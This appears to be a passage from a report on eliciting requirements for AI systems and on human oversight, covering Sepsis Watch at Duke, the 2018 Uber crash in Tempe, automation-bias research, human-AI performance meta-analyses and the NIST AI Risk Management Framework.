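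These findings are limited because most of the 161 studies rely on interviews, in which practitioners describe their own work. The review also left out studies that covered only public-sector developers, so it is a weaker guide to a project that a benefits agency runs itself than to one run by a company that sells the agency a tool.

### Techniques, and what each one misses

Teams that want to do better can choose from several established techniques. None is specific to AI, and NIST's guidance includes its own list.

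**Stakeholder mapping** normally comes first, because it determines whom the team will ask. An analyst lists everyone who builds, buys, uses or is affected by the system, then notes what each has at stake and how much say each has. At the agency, the list would start with caseworkers and claimants, then add appeals officers, advice centres and landlords whose rent depends on the benefit. The map works well for finding people who have a lot at stake and no say. It doesn't show what they need, and it leaves out anyone the analyst didn't think of.

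**Interviews** reveal people's reasons, worries and vocabulary. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes how Axetorn and colleagues studied what would make employees trust a company's human-resources chatbot. They interviewed six employees with different roles and different experience of AI, had the transcripts coded independently, and grouped the answers into themes. They then refined the results using findings from the literature and a two-day workshop with five AI experts. Interviews are limited because people leave out what they do without thinking, and sometimes describe the official procedure instead of the real one.

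**Observation of work** fills part of that gap. An analyst sitting beside a caseworker might notice that the caseworker phones a colleague in the housing department before opening any difficult file. No manual mentions this step, and a new system could easily remove it. But observation takes time, people may behave differently when watched, and a week of observation probably won't include rare problems such as a failed data import.

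**User stories** state a need in one sentence with a fixed form: "As a claimant, I want the letter to name the deposit in question, so that I can explain it." Developers like them because they are short enough to plan with. Deng and colleagues mention a variant, the "ethical user story", which records a real encounter with an AI system and helps a team think about its effects. Each story records one person's wish, so a set of stories won't show that the claimant's wish for time conflicts with the manager's wish for quick decisions. Teams can also write stories on behalf of people they have never met.

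**Participatory workshops** bring such conflicts into the open by putting people with different views in the same room. For example, caseworkers and claimants could go through an invented case together and mark where each would want a change. Mumford's design groups worked similarly. Workshops favour people who can get the afternoon off and are willing to contradict a manager. Claimants may also have good reason to keep quiet in front of the staff who decide their payments.

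**Goal models** are diagrams that break an aim into smaller goals and show which of them help or hinder each other. At the agency, "reduce losses to fraud" might lead to "find fraudulent claims" and then to "rank claims", while "treat claimants fairly" leads to "hear the claimant before deciding". A line would mark the conflict between that last goal and "decide every case this month". Vogelsang and Borg point to a framework by Nalchigar and Yu that links three diagrams, which cover the business, the analysis and data preparation. At CarCorp, such a diagram would at least have recorded how far a credit score above 500 was from the original aim. However, readers can mistake the guesses in a neat diagram for findings.

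In an **impact assessment**, a team writes down who a system might help or harm before taking it further. ISO, the international standards body, now has a standard for these assessments. At Microsoft, the second version of the company's Responsible AI Standard, published in June 2022, requires teams to complete an assessment early in development and update it at least once a year, when they add an intended use, and before a new release stage. For each intended use, teams fill in Microsoft's template with the stakeholders, the possible benefits and harms to each, and the consequences of failure and misuse.

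Microsoft's standard also connects the assessment to oversight. Teams have to identify who will operate, oversee and control the system, and what those people need to understand, including how to interpret its behaviour, when to override it, and their own tendency to rely on it too much. This is much more specific than "a human shall oversee the tool". But a team can fill in a table of stakeholders without consulting any of them, and a reviewer may not be able to tell from the form. Deng and colleagues found practitioners who feared that such work was becoming a box-ticking exercise because they lacked the time to do it properly. They also describe a template that Bogucka and colleagues designed with AI developers and compliance specialists, and that won praise for fitting into existing development work. The people affected by AI systems were not named among the template's designers.

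**Silent pilots** run the new system on live data while staff work as before, without seeing its output. The agency could have the tool produce its list for three months and withhold it from caseworkers. This would reveal broken data feeds, sudden jumps in the ranking and how many cases each caseworker would receive. Measuring accuracy would be harder, because caseworkers using their old methods might investigate only 60 of the 500 people on a silent list. The agency couldn't estimate how accurate the list was for the other 440 unless it also investigated a sample of them. And since nobody acts on the output, a silent pilot can't show how people will respond to it.

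Little evidence shows which technique works best. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* compares Axetorn and colleagues' approach with a tool that refines one user's specification, and notes that the evaluations don't establish which gives better coverage. Practitioners also have little guidance on adapting established methods to newer needs such as explainability. *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability* (2026) reports early results from a study in which eight practitioners tried this on a scenario at the lorry maker Daimler Truck. The main reason to combine several techniques is therefore that each misses different things.

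### Sepsis Watch at Duke

The team behind Sepsis Watch, a tool at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, took the social side seriously from the start and still discovered requirements after launch. Its work is unusually well documented. Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can lead to organ failure and death. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) reports that about one in five patients admitted to the hospital developed sepsis, and about one in ten of those died during their stay. Early treatment matters, but doctors have no single agreed way to diagnose sepsis, and even experts reviewing the same cases often disagree.

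The project began in 2016, when front-line physicians submitted a proposal to the hospital's innovation team. That team selected projects mainly by the importance of the problem and the room for improvement, and gave little weight to the technology's novelty. This is a sensible defence against the solutionism trap. The physicians could also learn from an earlier attempt to improve sepsis care, which had worn staff out with alarms. The new team included nurses, physicians from several specialties, statisticians, data engineers and interface designers, and it regularly consulted advisers on regulation.

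The tool works in the following steps:

1. When a patient is admitted to the emergency department, the software runs data from her electronic health record through a deep-learning model.
2. If the model puts her at high risk, a card with her details appears in an app on a dedicated iPad.
3. A nurse who is responsible for the iPad checks it regularly and telephones the emergency physician in charge of the patient.
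4. The physician decides whether the patient needs treatment for sepsis.
5. If so, the nurse follows her on the app until she has received the recommended treatment.

In terms of the four-stage model from 2000, the software gathers and analyses information, and people decide and act. The phone call also lets the physician hear from a colleague who can answer questions, instead of seeing an alarm on a screen.

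The team put less effort into making the model explain itself, and more into documenting it and checking its performance on the hospital's own patients. This was unusual, because many people assume that doctors won't trust a model unless they can see how it reached its output. Sendak and colleagues replied that doctors rely every day on laboratory tests they don't fully understand, because they know how reliable the tests are. The team's approach seems reasonable where local results are available and a doctor examines the patient anyway. It suits the benefits agency poorly, because a claimant has to answer the suspicion and can't do so without knowing what it is.

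The nurses who took on the iPad belonged to the hospital's rapid response team, which normally goes to patients whose condition is suddenly getting worse. Their new duty was officially to watch a list and make phone calls. *Repairing Innovation*, a study by Elish and Watkins for the research institute Data & Society, found that the nurses also had to manage a difference in rank, because they were calling physicians who outranked them to pass on a computer's score for the physicians' own patients. They put careful emotional work into presenting the score so that the physicians would listen. *Disruption and Repair*, Data & Society's conversation with people who worked on the project, adds that the nurses drew on what they knew of the team's schedules.

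Elish and Watkins call this *repair*. A new system disrupts existing habits, lines of authority and flows of information, and someone has to repair them before the system can work. At Duke, nurses did most of the repair, which was easy to overlook because it looked like ordinary tact.

This creates several requirements that a description of the software, or even of the five steps, would leave out. The nurse needs time on her roster for the calls as well as for watching the screen. She needs open backing from senior physicians, so that each call doesn't depend on her personal standing. She also needs enough information about the patient to answer the physician's first question. An organisation that copied the app without meeting these requirements would have only part of what made it usable at Duke.

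Observation had a better chance of revealing these requirements sooner than a silent pilot, which would not have helped because nobody makes phone calls during one. Elish (2018), an anthropologist, had already spent about 15 hours watching work in the emergency department and the cardiac intensive care unit, and about 20 hours interviewing staff. Such observation can reveal that a hierarchy exists, but people can only learn how much effort it takes to call someone across that hierarchy about a machine's score by doing it. This is a reason to plan for more elicitation after launch, and Sendak and colleagues recommend continuing feedback loops with stakeholders for similar reasons.

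The people who built and evaluated the tool also wrote the main account of it, which weakens the evidence. Elish had independent funding, but she co-wrote that account, so the two studies are not fully separate. They are more convincing about what the nurses did than about whether patients fared better as a result.

### Whether affected people should take part

Clinicians, who are the operators in this report's terms, helped to shape Sepsis Watch throughout. Patients, the affected persons, did not take part. The description of the team doesn't mention them, and the 27 interviews were with clinicians, technologists and administrators.

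One argument for including affected people is that they know things nobody else does. Only a claimant can report that she threw away the agency's letter because it looked like an advertisement. Another is that their priorities differ from those of AI practitioners. Deng and colleagues describe a survey by Jakesch and colleagues in which the American public gave more weight to transparency, accountability and privacy than practitioners did. Practitioners were more likely to put fairness ahead of performance. Even a well-intentioned team may therefore guess wrong about what the public wants. A third, democratic argument is that people should have a say in systems that have power over them, whether or not their contribution improves the product.

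Critics mostly accept these arguments but doubt that participation, as companies carry it out, achieves much. In "Power to the People?" (2022), Abeba Birhane and colleagues warned that organisations can use participation to make a project look legitimate while keeping all the decisions to themselves. For "The Participatory Turn in AI Design" (2023), Fernando Delgado and colleagues studied published projects and interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners. They distinguished four increasing degrees of involvement: consulting people, including them, collaborating with them, and letting them own the system. In most of the projects they examined, involvement was close to consultation. People could comment on features but had little influence on what the system was for or whether to build it.

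Deng and colleagues found that users usually become involved after the core features are in place, which supports this criticism. At the benefits agency, a consultation after the contract is signed can still improve the letters, but it can't easily change what the model predicts.

One reply is that organisations can correct late involvement by changing the timetable. ETHICS required teams to ask why the organisation should change at all before they chose any technology, and the Duke physicians started from a problem. Affected people have also had real influence on some systems' rules. In the WeBuildAI project (2019), Min Kyung Lee and colleagues worked with a charity that passes on donated food. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff each helped to build a model of how they thought donations should be allocated, and the final algorithm treated these models as votes. Birhane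 and colleagues themselves gave favourable examples, such as Māori efforts to keep control of their own language data.

A more sceptical reply is that early and deep participation takes more resources than many teams have. In the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, experts' schedules didn't match the project's, privacy rules stopped developers from showing data to clinicians, and companies struggled to recruit people from marginalised groups. Managers were also reluctant to show unfinished products to outsiders. These obstacles are real, but several depend on budget and priorities. A public agency has less excuse, because it already has the claimants' addresses and could pay an advice centre to run the sessions.

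Participation also leaves a conflict between groups that no method removes. Claimants may want a month to reply to a letter, while taxpayers may want suspicious payments to stop at once. If the agency involves both groups earlier, it still has to choose, but it does so knowingly and can record who disagreed. Before any consultation starts, the agency can test it by listing which decisions participants can still change. If they can change only the wording of the letters, the agency should describe the consultation as a review of the letters.

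### When nobody knows the uses in advance

All of these techniques depend on knowing how a system will be used. An analyst can interview claimants about a fraud tool because she knows that it ranks claims. A company that trains a general-purpose model, which can draft letters, write code and answer medical questions, can't map the stakeholders of uses that its customers haven't thought of yet.

Practitioners in the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed struggled to define a fair output when a model can produce almost anything and it is unclear which groups it will affect. Different organisations also provide the data, the model and the final product, so the people who know how the product will be used often can't see how the model was made. Older AI products have this difficulty too. *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development* (2026), a study of the systems cars use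 to detect their surroundings, required interviews at thirteen organisations, from a carmaker to data-labelling companies. But those organisations at least know that the product will be in a car.

Teams can look for requirements by systematically imagining how a system might be used. Deng and colleagues mention Farsight, a tool that Wang and colleagues designed with ten practitioners to help people spot possible harms while prototyping a product based on a language model. Farsight may suggest an affected group that a developer would have missed, but its suggestions remain hypotheses until someone checks them with the people concerned.

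The other approach divides the work between developer and deployer. The developer sets the requirements that apply across uses, such as which uses it supports and what it tells customers about known weaknesses, while the deployer gathers requirements for its own setting. This puts a heavy burden on deployers, who may have less expertise than the developer, but only they can talk to the caseworkers and claimants involved.

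Even a deployer's uses change. Suppose the agency buys a general-purpose assistant to summarise long files. A few months later, a caseworker pastes in a claimant's explanation and asks whether it sounds credible. The assistant now influences a judgement about the claimant's honesty, and nobody consulted claimants about this use. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* describes a milder case, in which the team has to reconsider what an AI agent should explain and how to assess its summaries because they have a new audience.

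The agency could handle this with a requirement on its staff: "Every month, the team manager shall read 50 logged requests to the assistant and report any use that the impact assessment does not list." The agency would then either forbid each reported use or assess it properly, which includes asking claimants. The sample will miss some uses, especially rare ones. If 1 request in 100 is about credibility, a random sample of 50 has about a 40 per cent chance of containing at least one, so the agency would probably notice within a few months. By then, the assistant would already have influenced some decisions.

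## From 2018: What experience and experiments showed about human reviewers

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a computer-controlled test car belonging to a division of Uber killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed, but she began to steer only 0.02 seconds before the impact. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data, its cameras and the employee's phone records. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), shows in detail how an oversight role can fail.

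### The safety operator in Tempe

The operator had to watch the road and the automated system, keep her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake, note unusual events on a tablet, and take control in an emergency. She was on the loop because the car drove itself unless she intervened.

The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The software labelled her a vehicle, then a bicycle, then something else, and ignored her earlier positions each time the label changed, so it couldn't predict her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it detected an imminent collision. Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second in such cases, partly to avoid violent stops after false alarms and partly to let the operator take over. When that second had passed, the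 system planned a gradual slowdown and sounded an alert, which gave the operator about 0.2 seconds to react.

The operator had been looking down. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she had spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads looking towards where she had put it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and react in time to prevent the crash.

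Uber had made this inattention more likely and more dangerous. Until the autumn of 2017, it put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person, with a simpler tablet, which allowed it to run more cars. The operator had to look away from the road occasionally to record events, and she had no colleague beside her who might have objected to the phone.

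A camera pointed at the operator, but nothing analysed the video during the drive, and supervisors rarely watched it afterwards. In the eleven months to February 2018, Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy and dismissed nine of them. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash.

Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking system during automated driving, because the system's radar could interfere with Uber's own. When Volvo, the manufacturer, simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, its system avoided the collision in 17. Uber had removed one safeguard and delayed another, and was relying on the operator to make up for both.

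The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against *automation complacency*, along with the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Automation complacency means paying too little attention to an automated system, typically because it seldom fails. The operator had completed the route 73 times in automated mode. Such experience gives a person little reason to expect trouble on the next trip, a problem Bainbridge had warned about in monitoring jobs generally.

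### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argued that human operators can protect a technology the way a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. When a complex system fails, the nearest person takes the moral and legal blame, even if she had limited control over how the system behaved, and the technology keeps its reputation.

Elish's main historical example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators there shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing, when the reactor was losing water through a valve that had jammed open. The control room had no direct indicator of the reactor's water level, so they inferred it from a tank, which stayed full. Managers had also kept the reactor running for weeks despite a troublesome pipe. The press nevertheless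 blamed human error in early headlines. Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but objects to treating them in isolation from the decisions of designers, managers and regulators.

The idea fits Tempe only in part. The operator could have put her phone away and would then probably have had time to act. But she had no say over the second operator, the braking delay or the disabled Volvo system. In 2019 prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was the only party convicted, although the NTSB had attributed the crash to several.

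A moral crumple zone is one way of filling a responsibility gap. At the benefits agency, the caseworker's name is on the letter. If a newspaper reports a wrong accusation, the agency can truthfully say that a human made the decision, and not mention the eight files a day.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Laws and official guidance often treat a human reviewer as the safeguard that makes a risky algorithm acceptable. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 such documents from around the world and argued that they depend on abilities people have not been shown to have. He used "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement when an algorithm produces a particular output, which is narrower than Gaube and colleagues' definition, which includes monitoring aggregate results.

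Many of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. An agency can satisfy such a rule by having someone approve every output without reading it. Other documents stress that officials must be free to depart from the algorithm's advice. Green argued that officials often use this freedom badly. In several US jurisdictions, judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and studies found that judges often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

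The most demanding documents call for "meaningful" oversight. None defines the term precisely, but it tends to mean that the reviewer can disagree with the algorithm, understands how it works and weighs all the relevant information for herself. Green cited experiments in which explanations made people trust an algorithm more even when it was wrong, and others in which seeing a model's inner workings made them worse at spotting its mistakes.

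If reviewers can't do what the rules expect, the rules may do harm by making a poor tool look safe. Green illustrated this with *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that judges could consult the COMPAS risk score when sentencing as long as it did not determine the sentence. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. But a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences.

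He proposed that agencies should have to prove their case before they use an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, in two stages:

1. **Justification.** The agency explains in writing why the algorithm is suitable. Some uses are ruled out altogether. For the rest, the agency considers how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If people are to work with it, the agency first tests whether they can, ideally with laypeople and then with practitioners, and plans how to monitor them afterwards.
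2. **Public approval.** The agency publishes the justification, and the public or an elected body reviews it. The agency can't use the algorithm until it has approval.

Under this proposal, the benefits agency would have to show that caseworkers caught enough of the tool's mistakes, not just promise that they would check the tool. To do this, it would have to test them on old claims with known outcomes, including some that the tool got wrong.

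One weakness of the proposal is that it holds the two alternatives to different standards. In uncertain cases it defaults to humans deciding alone, without requiring the same evidence that they decide well. Caseworkers without a tool also accuse innocent people. A fair test would compare the old process, the tool alone and the two together.

### Experiments on following wrong advice

Much of Green's evidence concerns automation bias. This bias can cause *omission errors*, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no alert, and *commission errors*, in which a person follows the system's advice even though other evidence contradicts it. Linda Skitka and colleagues found both in a 1999 experiment with a simulated flight task. People with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid missed events that the aid failed to report, and did worse at monitoring than people who had no aid.

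Experience makes reviewers less likely to follow wrong AI suggestions, but it does not eliminate the tendency. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that they were told came from an AI system. The least experienced group chose the right category about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figures were about 82 per cent and about 46 per cent.

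Police officers in London made a similar mistake outside the laboratory when they supervised a live facial recognition system. According to research that Green cites, they judged its matches to be correct at three times the actual rate.

A small trial from 2025 suggests that the effect persists with language models, as one might expect, since they produce fluent reasons along with their answers. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose, with advice from ChatGPT that they were free to ignore. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, which included how to evaluate its output. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. These doctors scored about 73 per cent on average, compared with about 85 per cent for those who received unaltered advice. The errors were far more frequent than a hospital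 would tolerate, and the model, GPT-4o, is now old, so the size of the effect is a poor guide to current practice. The trial does show that training on AI did not reliably protect doctors against wrong advice.

People also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. A reviewer told to be sceptical may accept fewer wrong outputs but reject more correct ones, and a study that counts only the wrong outputs she accepts will not measure the increase in wrongful rejections.

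### People, AI and the two together

Experiments can avoid that problem by measuring how well people do alone, how well the AI does alone, and how well the two do together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed the differences as *Hedges' g*, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. A value of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

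People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On the measures the experimenters chose, using only the stronger of the two would have been better on average.

The average combines two opposite results. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either (g = 0.46), but when the AI alone was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). In over 95 per cent of the arrangements, the human made the final decision after seeing the AI's input.

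One set of experiments in the sample varied the task but kept the design and the AI's accuracy the same. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in two of them.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73 | 55 | 69 |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73 | 81 | 90 |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust their own judgement over the AI's. People who can barely tell a fake review from a real one, for example, have little basis for deciding which of the AI's answers to reject. This remains a hypothesis because the experiments didn't directly measure how well people could tell when to trust themselves over the AI.

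Most of these studies used older kinds of AI, so Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. Much as with the older, less capable systems, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). But in the 171 results that also covered the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18).

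Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, but in the 2026 analysis, people improved more over working alone when the AI gave explanations. They also improved more when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This division of labour was also associated with better results relative to whichever of the two performed better alone. However, these comparisons are exploratory, since experiments that include explanations may differ from the rest in other ways.

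The newer analysis also warrants more caution than the older one. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage. The analysis covers only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to appear, so the most recent models are probably under-represented.

These findings are the best reply to Green. They show that some arrangements fail and others succeed, so the failure of badly configured oversight doesn't prove that all oversight fails. Green himself cites a study of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors, and he calls the room for improvement an open empirical question. The reply refutes the broad claim that people can't oversee algorithms. It doesn't refute his argument about the burden of proof, because nobody can tell whether an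 agency's arrangement works until someone tests it, or his point that good reviewers can't fix a system whose purpose is unjust.

When a tool outperformed the staff, giving a reviewer the final say tended to lower accuracy, which is a concern for anyone who buys a tool for that reason. But accuracy isn't the only reason to have a reviewer. A reviewer might prevent one disastrous error while causing several trivial ones, or give a claimant the hearing they are owed, and an average over experimental tasks wouldn't reflect either benefit.

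### How review can add errors

A conscientious reviewer can increase the number of errors. Suppose the benefits agency adds a second tool, which recommends "pay" or "refuse" for each new claim and gets 40 out of 1,000 wrong. A reviewer checks every recommendation, catches 60 per cent of the errors, and wrongly overturns 5 per cent of the correct recommendations. The reviewer corrects 24 errors but introduces 48, so the total rises from 40 to 64.

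She corrects 24 of the 40 errors, which leaves 16. But she also wrongly changes 5 per cent of the 960 correct recommendations, which adds 48 new errors. The total rises from 40 to 64, although she catches most of the tool's mistakes and accepts 95 per cent of its correct recommendations.

She reduces the total only if she overturns fewer than 24 correct recommendations, which is 2.5 per cent of 960. In general, if the tool's error rate is *e* and the reviewer catches a share *c* of the errors, the share *f* of correct outputs that she wrongly overturns has to satisfy

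*f* < *c* × *e* / (1 − *e*).

A more accurate tool lowers the limit on the reviewer's error rate. If the supplier cuts the tool's errors from 40 to 10, the limit falls from 2.5 to about 0.6 per cent.

The calculation treats all errors as equally serious. It assumes that each claim has only two possible outcomes, so overturning a wrong recommendation always gives the right one. It also assumes that the reviewer's two rates stay the same whatever the tool's accuracy, though people tend to be worse at noticing rare failures. Finally, it assumes that the right answer for each claim is known, though at a real agency it may take an appeal to establish it.

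The assumption about equal costs matters most here. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 claimants are entitled to payment, and the tool wrongly refuses 20 of them and wrongly pays 20 of the other 100. The table compares the tool alone with two ways of using the same reviewer.

| | Tool alone | Review of all claims | Review of refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals | 20 | 52 | 8 |
| Wrongful payments | 20 | 12 | 24 |
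| Total errors | 40 | 64 | 32 |
| Files to review | 0 | 1,000 | 100 |

Reviewing everything more than doubles the number of people wrongly refused money, because most claimants are entitled, so most of the reviewer's mistakes affect them. It would be worthwhile only if a wrongful payment were more than four times as bad as a wrongful refusal. Reviewing only the refusals reduces the total number of wrong decisions to 32. The reviewer is no more accurate than before, but a fifth of the recommendations she reviews are now wrong, instead of a twenty-fifth. At 90 minutes a file, she also needs 150 hours rather than 1,500.

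The agency would still have to accept four more wrongful payments than the tool makes alone. It would also have to measure the reviewer's two rates instead of guessing them. Most agencies that count overrides record only how often staff disagreed with the tool, which isn't enough to calculate either rate.

### Loss of skill

Working with the tool may also weaken a reviewer's ability to catch errors. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of quality is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

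In a study published in 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations that doctors did without such software at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that 19 experienced doctors carried out 1,443 of these unassisted examinations. They found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of patients before the introduction and 22.4 per cent after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points with a confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5.

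The decline remained after the researchers allowed for factors such as patients' age and sex. But they did not assign doctors or patients at random, and the patients in the two periods may have differed in ways the data didn't capture. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautioned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline. Budzyń and colleagues were also cautious, writing that continuous exposure "might" reduce detection, as the HMP Global Learning Network reported.

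Other work suggests that doctors may instead learn from the software. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls the result a reassuring signal. A doctor who sees the software mark a flat growth she had overlooked may learn to recognise the next one herself. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) examines both possibilities in a prospective trial, a better design for this purpose than looking back at old records.

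Loss of skill is therefore a plausible risk, but the evidence doesn't yet settle it, and colonoscopy may be a poor guide to casework. If the reviewer in the calculation caught 48 per cent of errors instead of 60, the share of correct recommendations she could overturn without adding more errors than she removed would fall from 2.5 to 2 per cent. The agency would notice the loss only if it regularly measured her work without the tool.

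### Remedies and what they cost

One remedy is to use *cognitive forcing functions*, which make reviewers think before they see the AI's answer. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three of them with 199 participants, requiring people to decide first, wait for the AI's suggestion, or ask for it. The functions reduced people's reliance on the AI when it was wrong, compared with simply showing a suggestion and an explanation.

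However, participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The benefit also went mainly to people who enjoy effortful thinking, so a tired caseworker who wants to clear her desk may benefit less than average. Deciding first also removes much of the time saving that led the organisation to buy the tool, because a caseworker who has to form her own view of a file needs the full 90 minutes, whatever the tool recommends.

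In return, the agency gets a record of her judgment before the tool could influence it. If the agency later learns the right answer, it can see how often she changed a correct decision to match a wrong recommendation, and how often a recommendation led her to correct a mistake. Few other arrangements produce these figures as part of ordinary work.

Nearly every oversight plan includes training, which reduces some aspects of automation bias. But according to the research Green reviewed, the bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify the output. Among the measures that agencies already use and researchers should evaluate, he lists requiring written justification and a supervisor's approval for overrides. Such rules may prevent careless overrides, but they also make it quicker to agree with the tool than to override it. An agency worried about automation bias should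 therefore at least require the same justification for agreeing.

After the Tempe crash, Uber changed operators' working conditions as well as their instructions. It put a second person back in the car, monitored operators' attention in real time, and kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on. It also limited testing to a one-mile loop at no more than 25 miles per hour. The NTSB judged that the second operator and the monitoring began to address the failures of supervision. The second operator cost Uber an additional salary per car, and the monitoring put operators under constant observation. Uber introduced the changes together, so how much each one helped is unknown.

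Few experiments have tested dividing a task between people and AI in advance. The 2024 analysis included only three, and their average gain (g = 0.22) could have been due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues thought that many decision tasks might have gone better if the AI had done only the parts it was clearly better at. The agency's second tool, for example, could check the arithmetic of a claimant's income while a caseworker decides whether a payment from a sister counts as income. The caseworker would then do a part of the job she knows instead of checking the tool's answers on the whole claim. The agency would first have to find out which parts the tool does better, and one person would still need to read the whole file for claims that don't divide neatly.

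## From 2021: What NIST asks for on requirements and oversight roles

Congress called for the AI RMF in a 2020 act, and NIST began work on it in 2021, the year Green published his case against relying on human reviewers. *NIST Releases Final Risk Management Framework for Developing Trustworthy AI* (2023), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, reports that NIST took comments on two working drafts before releasing the final version on 26 January 2023. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* records that more than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government contributed over 18 months. The guidance published with the framework cites Ackerman's social-technical gap, the five traps of Selbst and colleagues, Elish's moral crumple zones and Green himself, so NIST knew the research on how oversight fails.

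The framework is voluntary, so NIST can't penalise anyone for ignoring it. A customer can still require it in a contract, which is how a supplier of fraud-detection software might come to follow it.

### Functions, subcategories and the Playbook

The AI RMF divides risk management into four functions. *Govern* covers an organisation's policies, roles and culture. *Map* covers the setting of a particular system and the people it may affect, *Measure* the testing and tracking of its risks, and *Manage* the decisions about what to do with those risks. The functions break down into categories and then into 72 numbered subcategories, each of which describes in a sentence or two an outcome the organisation should reach. These are the ones that bear most directly on requirements and oversight:

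| Subcategory | Outcome, in brief | At the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| GOVERN 2.1 | Everyone knows who does what about AI risk and who reports to whom | A caseworker knows whom to ring about a faulty data import |
| GOVERN 3.2 | Policies tell apart the roles of people who work with AI and people who oversee it | The caseworker and the person who monitors the tool have separate job descriptions |
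| MAP 1.2 | People with varied expertise and backgrounds help to establish the context, and the organisation records their part | The project file names the welfare lawyer and the claimants' adviser |
| MAP 1.6 | Relevant AI actors supply and understand the requirements, and designers consider socio-technical implications | The specification contains the 14 days for an answer as well as the speed of the ranking |
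| MAP 2.2 | Documents state the limits of what the system knows and how people may use and oversee its output | Caseworkers know that the tool has hardly any data on students |
| MAP 3.4 | The organisation defines and assesses how proficient operators must be | A caseworker reviews test files before she works with the list |
| MAP 3.5 | The organisation defines, assesses and documents its oversight processes | The agency measures how many wrong suspicions caseworkers catch |
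| MANAGE 2.4 | Someone has the means and the responsibility to override or shut off a system that departs from its intended use | The duty manager can switch the ranking off |

The subcategories don't include methods, so NIST publishes a companion website, the Playbook, which gives reasons for each outcome, suggested actions, questions to answer in the organisation's records, and further reading. The actions are voluntary, like the rest of the framework, and an organisation can choose among them. NIST also writes *profiles*, which adapt the framework to a technology or a sector.

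### MAP 1.6: eliciting the requirements

NIST's example of a requirement in MAP 1.6 is "the system shall respect the privacy of its users". It would fail NASA's checklist because no test can determine whether a system respects privacy. At the benefits agency, it would also protect the caseworkers, who use the tool, rather than the claimants, whom the data describe.

In *Map*, the Playbook's pages on that function, NIST warns that AI development may outpace the documentation practices of traditional software. Without complete written requirements, teams may overlook what the business and its stakeholders need, fall back on confirmation bias and groupthink, and attend only to computational requirements. CarCorp's team did something close to this when its target drifted from good leads to credit scores above 500.

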